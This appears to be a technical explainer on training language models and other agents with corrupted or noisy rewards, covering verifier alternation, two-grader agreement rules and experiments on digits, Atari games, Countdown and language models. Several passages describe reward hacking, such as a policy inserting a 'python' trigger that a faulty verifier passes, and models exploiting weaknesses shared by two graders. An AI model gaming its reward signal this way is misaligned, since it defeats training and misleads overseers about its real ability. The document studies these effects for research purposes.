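In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a general limit for agents whose observed reward can differ from the true reward in some situations. If nothing restricts where or how the two can differ, every policy's worst-case regret (the true reward it misses) is at least half that of the worst policy.

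A correction method that uses only the rewards has the same problem as a monitor that has only the training record. If two kinds of answer always pass, the rewards are the same whichever kind is right, so the method will train the same policy in both cases. Determining which kind is right requires information from another source.

### Using a perfect verifier some of the time

The most direct source of outside information is a better grader. In a further experiment with their planted errors, Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. When the flaw had caused a plateau, using the perfect verifier on every tenth step mostly repaired the damage, and training was only delayed. When the flaw had caused a collapse, using the perfect verifier occasionally slowed the collapse but didn't stop it. Preventing the collapse required using the perfect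 verifier on every second step.

This fits their earlier result that the policy didn't exploit a "python" flaw that worked on 50% of rollouts. If the verifier is perfect on every second step, writing "python" in a wrong answer likewise earns a reward half the time. If it is perfect only on every tenth step, the trick still works 90% of the time.

Even when alternating between the two verifiers worked, the policy in most cases kept using the trigger, but it learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then passed nearly every response, so training steps that used it had little effect, and almost all the learning came from steps that used the perfect verifier.

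Alternation is practical only if the trainer can get enough perfect verdicts. In a 500-step run with 256 rollouts per step, using the perfect verifier every tenth step takes 12,800 verdicts, and using it every second step takes 64,000. Getting that many is easy when a program can check arithmetic, but probably not when an expert has to read each answer. El Mansouri and colleagues needed only about 1,500 labelled examples for GSM8K, but those gave just two error rates, measured once before training. Alternation instead checks the policy's current answers, so it can penalise a trick that the policy learned only a few steps earlier.

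### Requiring two graders to agree

Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to add a second imperfect grader. Everitt and colleagues showed that an agent can recover the true reward if it gets information about the same situation from enough sources. If at most $q$ of the sources are corrupt, more than $2q$ sources are enough, because the reliable ones form a majority. If there are only two graders and they disagree, neither has a majority, so the trainer needs a rule for resolving disagreements.

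Suppose each grader fails 20% of right answers and passes 30% of wrong ones:

| Rule | False negatives | False positives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 20% | 30% | 0.50 |
| Both must pass the answer, independent errors | 36% | 9% | 0.55 |
| Both must pass the answer, same false positives | 36% | 30% | 0.34 |
| Discard disagreements, independent errors | 6% | 16% | 0.79 |

If the errors are independent, requiring both graders to pass an answer removes most false positives but fails more right answers, so $J$ barely improves. Discarding answers on which the graders disagree works much better, although it loses 32% of right answers and 42% of wrong ones. If both graders pass the same wrong answers, requiring both to pass an answer is worse than using one grader, because it adds false negatives without removing any false positives.

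Shared errors are an even bigger problem if the policy can learn to trigger them. Requiring two graders to agree removes the reward for outputs that exploit only one grader's weaknesses, but training still reinforces outputs that exploit weaknesses in both. Two language models trained on similar text may well share such weaknesses.

Cai and colleagues' rechecks follow the opposite rule, passing an answer if either grader accepts it. This recovers false negatives but also lets in the second grader's false positives. In a sample of 500 answers, their rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier accepted 168 wrong ones, including an output that kept repeating an empty answer box. These false positives may be why rechecking without the correction lowered the scores of three of the four models.

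## How do small and realistic tasks test these effects?

To measure the effect of wrong rewards, an experimenter also needs to know the right ones. This is easy in a small task, where a program can supply every correct answer, but hard in tasks that resemble a developer's real work. However, small tasks leave out other features of real work. The simplest small task is a bandit, a one-step choice among a few actions.

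| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits | Whether a formula is right, since the exact average update is easy to compute | How an update on one input affects others |
| Digit classification with only right-or-wrong feedback | Whether errors cancel across similar inputs, and how policy gradient compares with cross-entropy | What a policy does when it can write any output it likes |
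| Control tasks and Atari games | How errors add up over many steps | How a pretrained model's habits affect the result |
| Generated arithmetic and Countdown puzzles | How a language model responds to errors of a known kind and rate | Whether real graders make those errors |
| Mathematics and programming benchmarks | Effects on tasks that developers care about | Why a score rose, if the model has seen the problems or the answer key is wrong |

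### A digit experiment with four graders

Digit classification is simple enough to predict on paper, but it still includes the effects of shared parameters. In this example, a network classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, and its only feedback is whether a grader passed each answer. The four graders below are equally accurate at the start, when the policy names all ten digits equally often and each grader misjudges 4% of the answers. No published study seems to have run this comparison, so the design is illustrative and the results are predictions.

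- Random flips: the grader reverses each verdict with a 4% chance, drawn afresh every time.
- Fixed wrong labels: a fifth of the images permanently carry a wrong label, chosen at random. On these images the right digit fails and one wrong digit passes, so two of the ten possible verdicts are wrong, and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.
- A confused pair: the grader takes every 4 for a 9 and every 9 for a 4. These digits make up about a fifth of the images, and again two of the ten verdicts are wrong.
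- An irrelevant mark: 4.4% of the images have a small mark in one corner, and the grader passes any answer to them. Nine of the ten verdicts are wrong, and 0.044 × 0.9 = 4%.

The control is the same network trained with cross-entropy, where each image's label is drawn at random from the digits the grader would accept.

| Grader | J at the start | Prediction for policy gradient | Prediction for cross-entropy |
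|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 0.92 | Close to clean accuracy, but needs more samples | Gives the right digit about 83% probability |
| Fixed wrong labels | 0.78 | Close to clean accuracy, unless it memorises the labels | Gives the right digit about 80%, and memorises sooner |
| Confused pair | 0.78 | About 80% accuracy, with all 4s and 9s wrong | The same |
| Irrelevant mark | 0.96 | Close to clean accuracy, even on marked images | Gives each digit about 10% on marked images |

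By the earlier formula for reward variance, a policy trained with random flips needs about 1.5 times as many samples as one trained with a perfect grader when the policy is right 10% of the time, and about 5.6 times as many when it is right 99% of the time. The cross-entropy network learns the frequencies of its labels. Only 83% of those labels are right, because the grader sometimes passes wrong digits, but the network's top choice should still be right.

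The fixed wrong labels and the confused pair have the same initial error rate, $J$ and number of mislabelled images, but accuracy should end about 20 points lower with the confused pair. The fixed wrong labels are random, so they differ across similar images and the right digit remains the most common label. With the confused pair, every 4 gets the same wrong label, so the errors don't cancel out. The less accurate policy would get the higher training reward, which should reach nearly 100% with the confused pair and stall near 80% with the fixed labels as long as the network doesn't memorise them.

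Policy gradient should also memorise wrong labels later than cross-entropy does, because it barely raises a label that the network considers very unlikely.

The mark should do little damage because every digit earns the same reward on a marked image, so the average update there is zero. The network also can't add marks to images, whereas the language models in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic study could write "python" in any answer. If the grader passed only the answer 7 on marked images, the network would probably learn to answer 7 on all of them.

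The graders' error rates also diverge during training. If training produces the predicted policies, the graders will misjudge 4%, 20%, 20% and almost 0% of answers, in the same order as the table.

### Published digit experiments

Researchers have mostly used this set-up with a perfect grader. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes it among the basic tests that any competent learning algorithm should pass. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) used it to compare policy gradient with cross-entropy, training a small network for 10,000 steps with 100 random seeds. Cross-entropy learned faster. Drawing more guesses per image brought policy gradient closer to, but not past, the result of its exact average update. Part of the gap therefore comes from the factor of $p$ by which the two updates differ, which more sampling does not remove.

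Osband's alternative gives more weight to successes that were unlikely under the policy and less to unlikely failures, and it closed about half the gap. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the average policy-gradient update raises the probability of the true digit relative to all the others, regardless of which wrong digit the policy named. The paper's method directly suppresses that wrong digit, and it learned fastest of the methods compared.

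*Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (Osband, 2026) contains the closest published test to the four graders. Osband added random noise either to every reward or only when the network answered 0. Plain policy gradient got worse gradually in both cases. His alternative also got worse gradually when the noise affected every digit. But it collapsed when the noise affected only 0 and had a standard deviation of about 1, as large as the reward for a right answer, because a rare, lucky 0 then looked like an important discovery. The noise averaged zero, so it favoured no digit and did not test a biased grader.

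Small experiments can also be hard to reproduce. In a 2024 attempt to repeat the digit experiment of Rolnick and colleagues, most networks scored below 60% with 50 noisy labels per clean one, compared with the high 80s in the original. The attempt used one seed, and its code kept training the same network from one noise level to the next, which could have affected the result.

### Games with altered rewards

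In a game, unlike in a digit task, an action affects what happens next and how long the episode lasts. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, altered rewards at random in two control tasks and several Atari games.

In CartPole, one of the control tasks, an agent balances a pole on a cart and earns +1 per step for up to 200 steps. The researchers changed some of these rewards to −1 and trained five algorithms, none of them a policy-gradient method. Average scores ranged from 98 to 188 at a noise rate of 10%, from 29 to 173 at 30%, and from 12 to 57 at 70%. If the noise rate is the share of rewards changed, the average reward per step is +0.8 at 10%, +0.4 at 30% and −0.4 at 70%, so at 70% an agent earns most by dropping the pole as quickly as possible.

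For the Atari games, they used PPO, with three runs per setting. They compared training on the noisy rewards with training on rewards adjusted by the backward correction, using the true error rates:

| Noise rate | Rewards | Alien | Carnival | Phoenix | Ms. Pac-Man | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Noisy | 1,835 | 1,239 | 4,609 | 1,709 | 849 |
| 10% | Corrected | 1,737 | 3,967 | 7,586 | 2,547 | 1,611 |
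| 30% | Noisy | 538 | 920 | 2,600 | 1,110 | 409 |
| 30% | Corrected | 1,669 | 4,220 | 4,172 | 1,470 | 728 |
| 70% | Noisy | 495 | 380 | 127 | 492 | 0 |
| 70% | Corrected | 1,806 | 4,089 | 4,970 | 1,448 | 493 |

The correction helped in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The published table has no scores for training on clean rewards, so it doesn't show how much of the damage the correction repaired.

Episode length may explain why the correction helped so much more here than it should under GRPO. In a one-step task, false positives add the same constant to every answer's average reward, and the baseline removes it. In a game, the agent collects that constant at every step, so an agent that survives longer collects more of it.

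Suppose one policy scores 5 points in 100 steps and another scores 2 points in 200 steps. If the grader flips 10% of the 0/1 rewards, the first policy receives an average total reward of 0.1 × 100 + 0.8 × 5 = 14, and the second receives 0.1 × 200 + 0.8 × 2 = 21.6. The second policy now receives more reward despite scoring fewer points, even though $J$ is 0.8. The backward correction restores the right order by removing the constant 0.1 added at each step. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) also notes that altered rewards can change which policy is best.

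In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li also tried estimating the error rates during training by treating the most common reward for each situation and action as the true one. With 70% of rewards flipped, this method still beat uncorrected training in all five games. That result is hard to explain, because the most common reward is the wrong one at that noise level, so the method should fail.

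### Countdown

In Countdown, a language model must combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target, and a program can check the result exactly. Budianu and Bejar used this puzzle to test remedies for MaxRL's sensitivity to noise, training a model with half a billion parameters for 50 steps. Flipping 10% of the checker's verdicts sharply lowered the model's accuracy on a single attempt.

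| Training with 10% flips | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain MaxRL | 29.8% | 74% |
| Less weight early on for prompts with few successes | 41.9% | 76% |
| The same, also dropping each group's least likely success and most likely failure | 47.0% | 70% |
| The same as the second row, also dropping each group's most likely success | 42.1% | 78% |

Dropping unlikely successes was meant to remove false positives, but it also removed genuine solutions that the model rarely found. That would explain why the model solved fewer problems in 32 attempts. The researchers ran each setting only once and saw results vary by about 2 points between runs, so only the larger differences are meaningful.

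They also replayed saved answers without any training. With 10% of verdicts flipped, 31% of MaxRL's total weight went to false positives. Requiring a second grader to agree cut this share to 4% when that grader was simulated with independent errors on 10% of answers. When it was a real language model, which accepted about a quarter of wrong answers, the share was 12%. A replay can measure an update, but it can't show whether the policy would learn to fool both graders.

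Their bandit, with 48 prompts and 12 possible answers, allowed a comparison that the language-model runs did not. When 20% of verdicts were flipped, accuracy fell from 89% to 70% with RLOO and from 67% to 25% with MaxRL. This supports the prediction that MaxRL is more sensitive to false positives. But even with perfect verdicts, MaxRL was 23 points behind RLOO in the bandit, whereas Tajwar and colleagues found that it did well on language models. So the bandit is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

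### Controls for a language-model test

Language models bring habits and memories from earlier training, so a test of reward errors needs more controls than a bandit does. Each of these prevents a particular mistake:

- A clean-reward run prevents blaming wrong rewards for a low score that came from a hard task or a short run.
- A random-reward run prevents crediting the grader's verdicts with a gain that the model would have made without them, as Qwen models sometimes do.
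- More than one model family prevents taking one model's quirk for a general rule. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, for example, flipped rewards did far more harm to Llama than to Qwen.
- Test items made after the model's training data prevent mistaking remembered answers for better reasoning, a known danger with Qwen on MATH-500.
- Several seeds prevent mistaking luck for an effect. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.8 points. With five runs of each, it is 1.3.
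- Tracking the oracle reward at every step prevents the conclusion that a policy is improving because its training reward is rising. It also reveals a collapse that a report of the best score would hide.
- Re-measuring error rates during training prevents the conclusion that a grader is still reliable because it was reliable at the start.

The last two are expensive when no program can check the answers. Stronger graders or experts can instead check a random sample of the current policy's answers at regular intervals.

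### Which predictions hold in language models?

Experiments on language models have confirmed several of the simpler predictions. When Rad and colleagues trained models on programming tasks, learning slowed as $J$ fell and reversed when $J$ was negative. Shang and colleagues showed that partial credit can stall a language model on a half-correct answer, as it does in a small bandit. Razin and colleagues found that training with an accurate reward model is slow when its rewards have low variance.

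The prediction that errors spread when they earn reward on many problems has less direct support. Li and colleagues tested it only on a very small language model. Larger models have exploited reward flaws shared across many problems, but those experiments did not isolate the effect of how widely a flaw was shared.

Other predictions remain untested in language models. No long run has shown that training with random errors eventually catches up with clean training. No experiment has planted errors only on rare outputs to see whether they stay harmless, or compared redrawn and fixed errors on the same problems over many passes. The largest model in the planted-error experiments had 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the most capable current systems have.

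There is even less evidence from many-step tasks. In *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026), Osband trained a small transformer to reverse sequences of ten tokens and replaced a share of the rewards with coin tosses. His method made far fewer mistakes than the standard ones when he replaced 1% of rewards. But the standard methods had high error at every rate he tried, so it's hard to tell how much the coin tosses harmed them. Each sequence also had a fixed length and a single reward, so the model couldn't collect extra false rewards by continuing longer, as a game-playing agent can. A language-model agent that earns a reward at every step could too, but there seems to be no published test of this.
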